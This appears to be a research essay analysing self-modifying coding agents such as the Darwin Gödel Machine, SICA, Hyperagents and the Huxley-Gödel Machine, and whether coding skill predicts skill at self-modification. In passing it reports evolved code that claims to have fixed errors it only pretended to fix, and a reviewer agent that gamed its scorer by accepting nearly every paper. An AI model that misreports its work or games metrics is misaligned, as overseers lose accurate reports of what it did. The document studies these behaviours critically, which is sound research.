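The transfer tests also measured only coding. The evolved agents wrote short programs in other languages and fixed bugs using other models. Zhang and colleagues did not compare how well the first and best agents edited the same scaffold in any of these tests.

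## Is self-modification just another coding task?

Whether the DGM's best agent is also better at rewriting agents depends on what the rewriting involves. Self-modification, like a SWE-bench task, ends in a patch to a repository. But it also requires deciding beforehand what the patch should do, and afterwards whether to keep the result.

### The parts of a self-modification

Suppose an engineer wants to improve a coding agent by hand. She reads the logs of failed tasks to find out what goes wrong, chooses a change, implements it and tests whether it helped. She is careful to preserve what already works, and if she can't find a clear fault from the logs, she leaves the code alone.

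A benchmark task contains only some of this work, and the agents in the DGM and SICA do only some of it themselves.

| Part of the work | In a SWE-bench task | In a DGM step | In a SICA step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose failures from logs | The issue describes the fault, and the agent finds its cause | o1 | The agent |
| Choose what to change | The issue largely settles this | o1 | The agent |
| Implement the change | The agent | The agent | The agent |
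| Judge whether it helped | Hidden tests | The search program, using benchmark scores | The search program, using benchmark scores, cost and time |
| Preserve what works | Hidden tests of existing behaviour | The archive | The archive |
| Leave the code alone if the evidence is weak | Never correct | Nobody | Nobody |

SWE-bench does test some diagnosis, since finding the cause of a bug in Django can take a lot of investigation. But the agent is told that there is a bug, and the bug usually appears every time the code runs. The log of an agent's failure is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues ran all their models at a temperature of 1.0, so the same agent may fail a task and then pass it on the next try. A failure can therefore come from the lack of a useful tool or just from chance.

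A scaffold change is also much harder to evaluate than a bug fix. A few unit tests can show whether a bug is gone, but to find out whether a new scaffold is better, the DGM has it attempt 60 tasks. This cost about $350 on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the score is still noisy.

Every SWE-bench task requires a change to the code, so an agent that submits an empty patch always fails. When an agent modifies itself, however, leaving its code unchanged is sometimes the best choice.

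### What the DGM agent does itself

Zhang and colleagues wrote the prompt for o1's diagnosis by hand, and o1 used it throughout the run. The prompt includes the log of only one failed task and requires exactly one plan, with no option to answer that there is too little evidence. It also omits the scores of the parent and its ancestors, so o1 cannot determine whether the previous change helped.

The prompt includes practical advice about improving agents. According to the prompt, o1 should not force the agent to use a particular tool, because the agent is already good at picking the right one. Tools should work in any repository, and the code should not contain open-ended loops where the agent could get stuck. The Polyglot version adds detailed rules for the format of tool descriptions. Without this advice, an agent would have to learn this from its own failed modifications, so the researchers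 supplied some of the self-modification skill.

The parent receives the description of the problem and o1's suggestion for implementing the change, which may name an existing tool to modify. This means o1 has also done some of the design work before the parent starts.

What remains still takes skill. Several agents in the archive tried to build a finer-grained editing tool, and Zhang and colleagues found that their implementations differed greatly and led to very different performance. Implementation was also the only part of the work that a better agent could do better. (Later experiments make the whole procedure editable.)

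SICA leaves more to the agent than the DGM does. Robeyns and colleagues gave the agent a tool that summarizes the results of earlier versions, and the agent uses it to find an improvement, which it then implements. So a better SICA agent could also be better at choosing what to change, but neither SICA's benchmarks nor the DGM's test that ability.

In both systems, the search program selects which versions to build on. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing the archive from the DGM, so that the latest agent that could still edit code always made the next change, even if its score had fallen. This variant reached 23.0% on SWE-bench, less than half the full DGM's score, and never got above its starting score of 14.0% on Polyglot.

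The agents in this variant also rewrote themselves but made almost no progress. Much of the DGM's success therefore depended on returning to good versions, which no agent had to be good at.

### One model edits, another takes the test

In the DGM's Polyglot run, the agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to edit its own code and o3-mini to solve benchmark tasks. A single line of the agent's code chose the model based on whether a setting called `self_improve` was on. The two jobs shared only the scaffold, so a higher Polyglot score could indicate better self-modification only if the scaffold's improvements also helped Claude.

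An appendix to the DGM paper reports a relevant test. Zhang and colleagues took the starting agent and the best agent from the Polyglot run and tested both on the full benchmark with two Claude models, one of which had made the edits.

| Model solving the tasks | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

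The paper presents these results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, which seems too generous. The full benchmark has 225 tasks, so a gain of 1.3 points is three tasks, and the standard error of such a difference is more than 4 points. A more natural reading is that the evolved scaffold corrected weaknesses in o3-mini that Claude mostly didn't have.

This makes it harder to link coding skill to self-modification skill in the Polyglot run. The search favoured parents whose scaffolds worked well with o3-mini, but even the best of those scaffolds had little or no measurable effect on Claude's coding. It may still have helped Claude edit agents, which takes more work across several files than a Polyglot exercise does, but nobody measured this. The SWE-bench run is better evidence because Claude 3.5 Sonnet both solved the coding tasks and modified the agents.

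Wang and colleagues, who built the Huxley-Gödel Machine, also used different models for the two jobs to save money. In their main comparison on SWE-bench, GPT-5 edited the agents and GPT-5-mini solved the tasks. On Polyglot, a large version of the open model Qwen3-Coder edited the agents and a small version solved the tasks.

Two models from the same family may well have similar weaknesses, in which case a scaffold that helps one should help the other. Wang and colleagues took the best agent from a longer search and ran it with GPT-5, and it solved 57% of SWE-bench Lite. But they do not report a GPT-5 score for the starting agent, so the result doesn't show how much the evolved scaffold helped the larger model.

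### Could the new features help with the next edit?

The best agent from the DGM's SWE-bench run contains six changes. Three affect the function that carries out a task, two improve the editing tool, and one changes how the agent communicates with its model. The agent uses the same code whether it is fixing Django or modifying itself. In the published SWE-bench changes, the `self_improve` setting only alters a label for the task, and nothing turns the new features off, so all six were probably active during self-modification, although Zhang and colleagues do not say so explicitly. Some would have been much more useful there than others.

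Viewing part of a file probably helped more on the benchmark than in self-modification. The agent's own main program had about 200 lines at the start and its editing tool about 150, so the agent could easily view either in full. Some Django files have more than a thousand lines. The starting agent could also already view part of a file with its shell tool, whose description included a command for printing a range of lines.

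The command to replace an exact piece of text is the best candidate for a change that improves both skills. Before this command existed, an agent using the editing tool to change one line of its main program had to rewrite the whole file and could damage another part by mistake. The new command leaves the rest of the file untouched, and it works only when the text matches exactly one place, which prevents the agent from changing the wrong one.

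**Shortening a long conversation** could matter even more for self-modification. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If a session exceeds it, the evolved agent has the model summarize the older messages, keeps the latest two unchanged, and tries again. This would help with any long job, and in SICA, self-modification takes far longer than a benchmark task. It is unclear how often agents in the DGM filled the context window while editing themselves.

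Retrying after an empty patch is useful if the agent meant to make a change but failed to save it, since the child would otherwise be a copy of its parent. But the check can't distinguish this from a deliberate decision to change nothing. An agent that concluded that o1's proposal was a bad idea and submitted an empty patch would be told to try again and change the main source code. That is always good advice on SWE-bench, but in self-modification it removes the agent's only way to reject a proposal.

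The DGM limits the damage by keeping the parent in the archive, so a bad child wastes an evaluation but doesn't replace anything. The same feature could do real harm in a system that kept only the latest version.

**Making several attempts and choosing the best** also works in both settings, but the choice relies on different evidence. The agent now makes three attempts at every task, runs the project's existing tests on each valid patch, and picks the patch with the best result. A later edit restricted the model judge to breaking ties. When the agent modifies itself, the existing tests come from its own repository. They can show that an editing tool still works, which should reduce the number of broken children, but not that the child will solve more tasks.

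This feature also built on existing code. The starting agent already had functions for finding and running a project's tests, scoring the results and breaking ties, and the edit connected them.

**Remembering earlier attempts**, the feature that sounds most relevant to self-improvement, works only within a single task. Sakana AI describes it as a history of "what has been tried before (and why it failed) when making new ...", but in the code the list of attempts starts out empty for every task. An agent can use its first attempt at a proposal to improve its second, but it has no record of what its ancestors tried or which of their changes lowered the score. SICA's archive provides that kind of memory.

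Along with the new tools and checks, the agents wrote 13 small tests of them, and these tests could help only with self-modification. One confirms, for example, that the replacement command rejects text that occurs several times. The tests don't help an agent fix a Django bug, so they don't raise its benchmark score. But a later modifier that runs them can find out that it has broken a tool before it submits its patch. The search kept the tests because they came with changes that it kept for other reasons.

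Harmless but useless code can survive in the same way. Wang and colleagues describe an agent from their experiments as having learned to make several self-modifications in one step, and they publish part of the code. One function is supposed to diagnose and fix errors. When a Python module is missing, the function only writes a message that it "would attempt to install" the module, with a comment in the code that the installation is left out to avoid side effects. It then returns the value that, according to its documentation, means the errors are fixed.

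Wang and colleagues also found that many of their agents saved their edits as patch files inside their own repositories. Later patches therefore included changes to earlier patches, with several layers of plus and minus signs. The team suggests that this format could encourage long-term thinking, since it shows how one modification affects the next. But the patch files may just be clutter that later agents have to read. That clutter probably wouldn't show up in benchmark scores until it made tasks harder to solve.

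### Agents that can no longer modify themselves

Nearly half of the children in the DGM's SWE-bench run could not edit code, although every parent had shown that it could.

A mistake can do more damage in self-modification than in an ordinary coding task. An agent that submits a faulty patch for Django fails one task and starts the next with its tools intact. If it makes a similar mistake in its own editing tool, the child may fail every task and be unable to repair itself. If each modification had a 51.3% chance of success and there were no earlier version to go back to, five in a row would all succeed only about 4% of the time. An agent that codes slightly less well but checks its work more carefully might therefore be better at self-modification.

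SICA broke down in another way when Wang and colleagues compared it with the DGM and their own system, giving each a budget of 800 task evaluations. After 360 evaluations on SWE-bench, SICA's self-improvement steps began to fail repeatedly because the text exceeded the model's context window. It could make no further modifications, and Wang and colleagues list its running time as "infinite loop".

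SICA tests each version on all 60 tasks, so 360 evaluations cover only six agents. By then its best agent had solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 40% for the starting agent. SICA always uses its best version as the modifier, so the agent that could not complete another self-modification was also the top scorer. This rule probably also explains the loop, because a failed step produces no new agent and SICA picks the same one again. The DGM chooses parents by a weighted draw, so it would eventually have tried a different one.

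The most likely cause is that SICA lets the modifier consult the whole history of the run, which keeps growing. A benchmark task has no such history, so the scores did not show the problem. SICA used its full budget on Polyglot without this problem, perhaps because the shorter tasks produced shorter logs.

This comparison should not count heavily against SICA's original design. Wang and colleagues started all three systems from the DGM's initial agent, a single loop with two tools, so that they would begin equal. Robeyns and colleagues had started SICA from a more elaborate agent. It could hand part of a job to a sub-agent, which returned a short answer and discarded the rest of its text. A separate model checked every 30 seconds for loops and other problems, and could stop an agent that was stuck. With these safeguards, SICA completed its 15 iterations. Context management thus mattered for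 self-modification in a way that the benchmark scores did not reflect.

### Is implementation the bottleneck?

Defenders of the DGM's assumption can accept most of this and still reasonably argue that coupling holds. An agent doesn't have to be good at every part of self-modification, as long as implementation is the part that goes wrong most often. Because so many child agents are broken, the obvious way to get better ones is to make fewer coding mistakes, which a coding benchmark tests.

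A simple model shows how far this reply goes. Let $q$ be the chance that a proposal is worth implementing, $r$ the chance that the parent implements it properly, and $g$ the average gain when both happen. If bad proposals and failed implementations gain nothing, because the search can always return to the parent, the expected gain per step is

$$G = q\,r\,g$$

Suppose $q$ is 0.4 and $g$ is 5 percentage points. If half of all implementations succeed ($r$ = 0.5), a step gains 1 point on average. Raising $r$ to 0.9 increases this to 1.8 points, so better coding makes the agent much better at self-modification. But even perfect implementation would give only 2 points. After that, an agent could keep improving at coding without getting any better at self-modification, unless it also found better things to change.

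In the DGM, $r$ can't have averaged much more than a half, given the share of broken children, so coupling had plenty of room to raise it. The differences between the agents' editing tools also suggest this. But $q$ depended mainly on o1 and its fixed prompt, so selecting better coders could do little to raise it.

On this view, coding skill and self-modification skill are strongly coupled while agents are weak, and the coupling fades as they improve. It would also fade sooner with a stronger model, which presumably produces fewer broken child agents from the start.

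SICA's results are less favourable to the reply. Robeyns and colleagues included two small benchmarks of skills that an agent needs to implement a change. In one, the agent had to edit a file to match a given later version, and in the other, it had to find where a project defines a particular name. Between the first and last versions of the agent, the file-editing score rose from 82% to 91% and the search score from 35% to 40%, while the SWE-bench score rose from 17% to 51%.

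The first of these skills had little room to improve, and Robeyns and colleagues attribute the low scores on the second partly to faulty tasks. Still, much of the rise on SWE-bench seems to have come from something other than more accurate editing. Greater speed under SICA's tight time limit is one likely source, but speed matters much less in a long self-improvement step.

If the defenders are right that selecting better coders produces better implementers, the share of the DGM's children that can edit code should rise during a run and then level off. Zhang and colleagues report only the average for the whole run, but they have released the models' output logs, so other researchers could check for this pattern.

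## Experiments that hold the modifier fixed

A rising share of functioning child agents would show that the DGM's agents had become more careful implementers, but not that their edits had become more useful. A more direct test is to have the first agent make every edit in a run. If scores rise just as fast as when the evolving agents do the editing, the later agents' skill as modifiers added nothing, whereas slower progress would show that it helped. Researchers can also have different agents edit copies of the same code and compare the results.

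### The first agent makes every edit

The DGM's developers ran the first kind of test. They kept the archive, the parent selection method and the benchmark the same, but parents no longer edited themselves. Instead, the initial agent, with its two crude tools, edited a copy of the parent's code. Zhang and colleagues note that this makes the DGM work like ADAS, whose meta agent also never changes.

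On SWE-bench, the best score rose in the early iterations and then levelled off, while the full DGM kept finding better agents. The table also includes the DGM's two other variants, in which agents did edit themselves.

| Version | Who edits | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Working children (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | The parent | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Fixed modifier | The first agent | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
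| Top scorer is always the parent | The parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not reported |
| No archive | The parent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

Fixing the modifier lowered the DGM's final score by 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. With the first agent making every modification, the score still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench, from 20.0%, and by 14 on Polyglot, from 14.0%. The full DGM gained 30 and 24 points, so more than half of the improvement on each benchmark did not require a better modifier than the first agent.

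Better modifiers or luck may explain the rest. Zhang and colleagues plot one run of the fixed-modifier version on SWE-bench and mention no repeats on either benchmark. On Polyglot, three runs of the full DGM had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the fixed-modifier version varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. The 10-point gap on Polyglot is three times that, so it is probably real. The SWE-bench gap can't be judged this way because the variation between identical runs there is unknown.

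The share of working children is better evidence because it depends on every edit in the run, not just the few that led to the top agent. Of the 80 children in each run, about 41 worked in the full DGM and 26 in the fixed-modifier version. The difference is roughly 2.5 standard errors, though the true uncertainty is larger because children with a common ancestor may fail for the same reason. The variant without an archive fits the pattern too, since its agents hardly improved at coding and produced as many broken children as the first agent did.

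The result for the greedy variant, which always takes the top scorer as the parent, is harder to explain if better modifiers help a lot. Its modifiers eventually scored almost twice as high as the first agent on SWE-bench, but the variant finished within two points of the fixed-modifier version on both benchmarks. Better modifiers may help only when the search can also branch from weaker agents. Alternatively, single runs of the same system may differ by more than the repeated Polyglot runs did.

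### What whole runs cannot separate

Even if every gap in the table is real, the ablation doesn't measure self-modification skill as defined earlier. That definition requires all modifiers to start from the same agent, but the two runs share a starting point only at the first iteration. After that, the full DGM's modifiers work on better agents than the fixed modifier does, and one good early edit can raise the scores of all later agents built on it.

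The fixed modifier's job also gets harder as the files grow, because its editing tool can only overwrite whole files. One of the edits behind the best SWE-bench agent lengthened the main program from about 200 lines to about 275. The levelling-off may therefore have happened because the first agent handles long files badly, rather than because a fixed modifier always runs out of useful changes. A single good editing tool might fix that, in which case the full DGM's lead would come from one early improvement in its modifiers, with no compounding afterwards.

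A run of the full DGM on SWE-bench also cost more, at about $22,000 compared with about $10,000 for the fixed-modifier version. Much of the extra money went on evaluation, since a working child agent is tested on at least 60 tasks and a broken one on only 10. But the evolved agents could also make up to three attempts at each edit, so some of their advantage as modifiers may come from spending more per edit. The first agent might have narrowed the gap with the same number of attempts.

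The comparison also provides little evidence about selection by score. Because it compares changing modifiers with a fixed one, it can show that the DGM's agents became better modifiers during the run, but not that the high scorers among them were better modifiers than the low scorers. The DGM's method of choosing parents relies on that second assumption.

In the Polyglot run, Claude edited the agents while o3-mini solved the tasks, and the best evolved scaffold barely changed Claude's own Polyglot score. Either the evolved agents became better modifiers without a matching rise in Claude's measured coding skill, or the 10-point gap was due to chance. Neither explanation supports the idea that a higher coding score makes an agent a better modifier.

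### Hyperagents

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues remove the fixed diagnosis step that o1 performs in the DGM. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which solves problems, and a modifier, which they call the meta agent. The meta agent edits the program, including its own code, so a hyperagent can change how it solves tasks, how it diagnoses failures and how it chooses what to edit.

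The first hyperagent is very simple. Its task agent answers with a single model call. Its modifier has a shell and a file editor that can already replace an exact piece of text, a feature the DGM's agents had to invent. The program gives the modifier the location of past evaluation results and the number of iterations left, but the modifier's starting prompt is only "Modify any part of the codebase", followed by the location of the code, with no mention of a goal.

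A hyperagent cannot change the language model, the tasks, the scoring or the number of iterations. It cannot change how parents are selected either, except in a preliminary side experiment. Selection uses the DGM's formula, but with the average of the three best scores so far in place of the fixed midpoint of 50%. A hyperagent's weight therefore still depends on how well its task agent does, so one with an excellent modifier and a poor task agent will seldom become a parent, even though it may be the right one to choose.

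Zhang and colleagues first ran hyperagents on Polyglot, with the same models as the DGM and the same 80 iterations. In the median of five runs, the score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7% of tasks (95% interval 23.1% to 28.0%). The DGM's score had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%. Hyperagents gained slightly more but finished slightly lower, and Zhang and colleagues call the two comparable.

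This is roughly what we would expect if coding skill and self-modification skill rise together. The DGM's agents could become better modifiers only by getting better at implementing o1's proposals. Hyperagents could also improve how they diagnosed problems, remembered earlier attempts and chose edits. If coding skill were a poor guide to self-modification skill, this extra freedom should have given hyperagents an advantage, but none appeared.

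But two complete systems can tie even when they differ in ways that cancel out. The DGM had o1's reasoning and a long prompt of hand-written advice about improving coding agents. Hyperagents began with a one-line prompt and had to work out the rest, so they may have caught up because their modifiers improved in ways that a coding score doesn't capture. Both systems also chose parents by their Polyglot scores, so the comparison doesn't include a search that selects for anything else. A run in which the first hyperagent made every edit would have helped to show whether better modifiers explain the tie, but the Polyglot results cover only complete hyperagents.

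### Outside coding

Zhang and colleagues then ran the systems for 100 iterations on two other kinds of task at once. In paper review, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a leading machine learning conference accepted it. In reward design, the agent writes a reward function, Python code that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while it learns to move. During the search, the robot has to walk forward. In the final test, the agent writes a new function to make the robot raise its body as high as possible, which works best if the robot learns to jump.

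The table gives median test scores over five runs, with 95% intervals.

| System | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First hyperagent, before any edits | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM with its instructions rewritten by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents, first modifier makes every edit | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
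| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |

Most of the difference between 0.0 and 0.710 on paper review comes from the format of the answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that the first agent scored zero because it didn't give its answer in the form the scoring program expects. One later hyperagent accepted 99% of the papers and was right 49% of the time, so an agent can get about half the marks by writing "accept" in the right place, without judging the papers. The improvement in reviewing itself is closer to 20 points than to 70.

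The original DGM's failure is also stronger evidence about o1's instructions than about how well its agents make modifications. o1 was instructed to plan improvements to the agent's coding ability, whatever the task. With instructions rewritten for the new tasks, the DGM reached 0.590, and hyperagents were not significantly better on either task. Hyperagents therefore correct automatically for a mismatch that a person can also correct by rewriting the instructions.

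Here Zhang and colleagues did include a fixed modifier, which performed much worse than the full system on both tasks. They report p < 0.05 for these differences, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. If each of the five runs counts as one observation, the smallest exact two-sided p-value possible with this test is 0.0625, so they must have used a one-sided test or an approximation. The gap on paper review is still hard to attribute to chance because the two intervals are far apart, but the intervals for reward design almost touch.

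### Improvement@k

These are still comparisons of whole runs. Improvement@k measures a modifier by itself. A fixed modifier $M$ receives a starting task agent $A$ and produces up to $k$ new agents from $A$ and its descendants. Write $G$ for the search procedure, $T$ for the test tasks and $\mathcal{A}^{(k)}$ for the set of new agents. Then

$$\text{imp@}k(M,A,G,T)=\max_{A'\in\mathcal{A}^{(k)}}\text{Evaluate}(A',T)-\text{Evaluate}(A,T)$$

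Taking the maximum test score would favor an agent that scored well by luck. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues instead choose the agent with the best score on separate validation tasks and report its test score.

The average improvement@k over repeated runs estimates self-modification skill for a budget of $k$ attempts, measured on the new task instead of coding. Later attempts can build on earlier ones, so the result depends partly on how the search selects the next agent to edit.

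The test task, which none of the modifiers had encountered, was grading solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The agent receives the problem, a reference solution, a candidate solution and grading guidelines. It awards 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and its score is the share of its grades that match an expert's. All modifiers ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents used OpenAI's o4-mini for grading.

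The first hyperagent's modifier produced almost no improvement in 50 attempts, with a median improvement@50 of 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130). Zhang and colleagues then took one hyperagent from each of the five runs on paper review and reward design, and their modifiers reached 0.630 (0.540 to 0.630).

The researchers also tested agents from the hand-customised DGM as modifiers. These agents came from runs that had reached 0.590 on paper review, but their result as modifiers was only 0.0 (0.0 to 0.010). They appear to have had task skill without self-modification skill. However, they worked within the DGM's search procedure, with its fixed instructions, while the hyperagents worked within their own. The researchers would have had to run both kinds of modifier within the same procedure to show that the modifiers themselves caused the poor result.

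How they picked the agents to transfer matters as well. They did not take the top scorers. They ranked each agent $i$ with at least three descendants by a growth score:

$$G_{0.6}(i)=\frac{1}{|D(i)|}\sum_{j\in D(i)}(\alpha_j-\alpha_i)\,0.6^{\,\text{dist}(i,j)}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the agent's score, $D(i)$ is the set of its descendants, and $\text{dist}(i,j)$ is the number of generations to descendant $j$. A child that beats its ancestor by 20 points adds 12 to the sum, and a great-grandchild with the same lead adds about 4. So the transferred hyperagents were ones whose descendants had already improved quickly. The experiment shows how good such agents are as modifiers, but not whether a search that looked only at scores would have found them. (Whether scores predict descendants is a question for the archives.)

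### Swapping the two halves

When a hyperagent is transferred to a new task, the gain could come from its modifier or its task agent. Zhang and colleagues separated the two by undoing some of the edits that had produced each hyperagent. To transfer only the modifier, they removed every change to the task agent's file, which restored the original task agent. To transfer only the task agent, they removed the changes to the modifier instead. They then gave each combination 50 attempts at maths grading, with its modifier held fixed.

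| Transferred part | Median improvement@50 | 95% interval | The five runs, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modifier and task agent | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 |
| Modifier only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 |
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the modifier. The first two rows have the same mean, 0.606, so adding the evolved task agent to the evolved modifier produced no measurable gain.

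This is the clearest evidence so far that the two skills can vary separately. Before any editing, the transferred hyperagents and the first hyperagent all had a median score of 0.0 on maths grading. The transferred hyperagents then improved their graders by about 60 points, while the first hyperagent hardly improved its own. The task agents from the transferred hyperagents, which had evolved to be good at reviewing papers and designing rewards, were of little use to an unimproved modifier.

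Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to features that the modifiers had added to themselves. These included a tracker that records every generation's scores and computes whether they are rising, and a memory in which the modifier writes down what it tried and what went wrong. In one run, the modifier noted that the latest change had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of papers and had cut its accuracy from 61% to 52%, and the next edit was meant to correct this. Other additions included checks for lopsided answers and instructions to make bolder changes early in a run and safer ones towards the end.

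Most of these features help with diagnosing failures and judging whether a change worked. Coding benchmarks test these parts of self-modification least, and in the DGM, o1 and the search program handle them. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on reading the code. Removing one feature at a time and remeasuring improvement@50 would show which ones matter.

### How far the swap result reaches

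Each row of the swap has only five runs, and the intervals are little more than the range from the worst run to the best. One of the task-agent-only runs reached 0.56, higher than the weakest run with an evolved modifier. An evolved task agent can evidently help a lot sometimes, but five runs are too few to estimate how often.

The starting score of zero is a bigger problem. As in paper review, the first task agent failed because of its output format. Once the format is right, o4-mini can probably do much of the grading by itself. One evolved grader's instructions were based on the assumption that about 35% of solutions deserve full marks. If that is roughly correct, a program that always awarded 7 points would score about 0.35. Much of the 0.63 may therefore come from one repair to the output format, which an evolved modifier finds within 50 attempts and the original modifier usually doesn't.

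The modifier does need skill to find that repair, because it has to notice from the logs that every answer fails in the same way. But the first modifier was severely handicapped by its prompt, which told it to modify the code without giving a goal. One evolved modifier's prompt includes a summary of past results and tells the model to look for weaknesses. A person could have written that prompt in a minute, and it would be useful to know how much of the gap it closes.

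Format played no part in one further experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues combined a transferred modifier with ProofAutoGrader, a carefully written grader published with the benchmark. After 200 iterations, accuracy on the full benchmark had risen from 0.561 to 0.601. This gain was much smaller, and there was no run with the original modifier for comparison. The full benchmark also includes the tasks that the search used.

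No run in the swap started from or ended with a coding benchmark. The transferred hyperagents came from paper review and reward design and went on to grade mathematics. Reward design does involve writing code, but only short Python functions. A hyperagent also keeps its task agent and its modifier in separate files, so an edit can easily improve one without changing the other. In the DGM, the same code does both jobs. The swap shows that the two skills can separate in a system built to allow it, but they may still be closely tied in a coding agent.

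Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the transferred hyperagents kept their lead when every modifier could keep improving itself. After 200 iterations on maths grading, runs that began with transferred hyperagents had a median score of 0.640 (0.550 to 0.720), and runs that began with the first hyperagent had 0.610 (0.510 to 0.680). The better modifiers had saved time, but the other runs had almost caught up, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

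A fixed transferred modifier reached 0.630 after 50 attempts. Another 150 iterations with self-modification switched on raised the median by one point. Zhang and colleagues note that gains get harder at higher scores, and ProofAutoGrader's 0.670 on the same test suggests limited room for improvement. They accept that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Early and late agents on the same code

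To test coupling, coding agents from early and late in a run would each have to edit the same agent with the same budget. Neither experiment does this, because the DGM ablation concerns coding agents but never gives two modifiers the same starting point, and the swap, which does, doesn't involve coding.

*RSIFlow* (2026) describes a system with an evolving modifier. Several versions of the modifier each edited the same initial task agent, and the resulting agents were tested on two benchmarks each in coding, tool use and question answering. The initial agent averaged 48.25 on coding, 29.70 on tool use and 34.52 on question answering. The first version of the modifier raised question answering to 44.62 but left coding almost unchanged at 48.30. A later version gave the best result on tool use, and the ranking of the versions differed between areas. Self-modification skill may therefore not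 be a single quantity, even when the starting agent is the same. The comparison doesn't include the modifiers' own coding scores, so it can't show whether better coders make better modifiers. It is also not clear that all versions had equal budgets.

A full version of the experiment could take perhaps six modifiers from the archive of a finished DGM run, including the first agent, the best one, and some late agents with low scores. The low scorers matter most because if they edit as well as high scorers of the same age, then late agents are better modifiers for some reason other than their scores, and selecting parents by score does not help the search.

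Every modifier would first receive the same list of proposals, so that only implementation varied. In a second round, each would read the same failure logs and choose its own changes. One language model would do all the editing and solving, to avoid the mismatch in the DGM's Polyglot run. The budget would be set in dollars or tokens, since some agents make three attempts where others make one.

A hand-built scaffold that already has a good editing tool would be a fairer agent to edit than the DGM's bare first agent, because a late modifier can simply give the first agent its own tools. Hiding the modifier's source code wouldn't prevent this, because the model reads descriptions of its tools in every session. Repeating the test on a late DGM agent would show whether late modifiers are better in general or only at editing the kind of code their ancestors wrote.

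The experiment is affordable if the researchers choose the benchmark well. Suppose the scores of one modifier's children have a standard deviation of 12 points, including the noise from a 60-task test. To make a 4-point difference between two modifiers' average children equal to two standard errors, each modifier needs

$$n=2\left(\frac{12}{2}\right)^2=72$$

children. At the DGM's prices, testing them would cost about $25,000 per modifier on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only about $360 on Polyglot with o3-mini, plus the cost of the edits. Checking only whether the children work is cheaper still on SWE-bench. To tell a 51% success rate from a 33% one at the same level of confidence takes about 55 children per modifier and ten tasks for each child, or roughly $3,200.

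Zhang and colleagues already have five Polyglot runs of hyperagents in which the modifier and the task agent evolved together. They could repeat the component swap on those runs, with the original coding agent as the common starting point. If the evolved modifier again produced nearly all of the gain, the two skills would have diverged in coding too. If the evolved task agent produced as much of the gain, even when paired with the original modifier, that would suggest that inherited tools matter more in coding than the skill of the agent making the edit.

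## Do high-scoring agents have better descendants?

Wang and colleagues examined the archives of finished runs while developing the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which chooses parents by how well their descendants do. They found that an agent's own score only weakly predicted its descendants' scores, and they call this the Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch. A mediocre agent's descendants may improve even when a high scorer's never do.

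### Scoring a whole clade

The clade metaproductivity (CMP) of agent $a$ is the expected quality of the best agent that its clade (the agent and all its descendants) will contain when the search ends:

$$\mathrm{CMP}_\pi(T,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'\in C(T_B,a)}U(a')\Big]$$

Here $T$ is the current archive, $T_B$ is the archive when the budget runs out, and $C(T_B,a)$ is the clade of $a$ in $T_B$. $U(a')$ is the share of all tasks that agent $a'$ solves. The search rule $\pi$ matters because an agent it does not select will have no further descendants. Since the clade includes $a$ itself, an excellent coder whose children score poorly still has a high CMP.

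Nobody can know the CMP during a run, because it depends on agents that do not exist yet. HGM estimates it from the tests so far:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{tests passed by all agents in the clade}}{\text{tests taken by all agents in the clade}}$$

Suppose agents A and B have two children each, and every agent has taken 20 tests.

| | Own passes | Children's passes | Clade estimate |
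|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 | 10 and 8 | 30/60 = 0.50 |
| Agent B | 8 | 13 and 15 | 36/60 = 0.60 |

A has the higher score, and the DGM's formula would make it 2.7 times as likely as B to be chosen as a parent, even though B is the better parent when judged by its clade.

HGM adds some randomness to the choice through Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a number from a Beta distribution centred near the clade estimate, and the agent with the highest number makes the next modification. The distribution is wider for clades with few tests, so the search still tries them. Early in a run, B's number would be higher than A's about 86% of the time.

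However, B's better child would win more often than either of them. It passed 15 of its 20 tests and has no children, so its clade estimate is its own score of 0.75. HGM therefore still relies on an agent's own benchmark score until that agent has descendants.

The estimate is also an average, whereas CMP concerns the best agent in the clade. HGM reduces this difference by giving more tests to agents that are doing well, so they count more in the average.

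### What the theorem covers

Wang and colleagues prove that someone who knew every agent's true CMP could implement a Gödel Machine, Schmidhuber's program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Their Theorem 1 makes these assumptions:

- Only the quality of the final agent counts.
- Quality means performance on test tasks, and the expected result of a test does not depend on when it happens or what came before.
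- Proofs cost nothing, and the machine knows how to calculate an agent's quality.
- Each self-modification uses exactly one unit of a known, finite budget.

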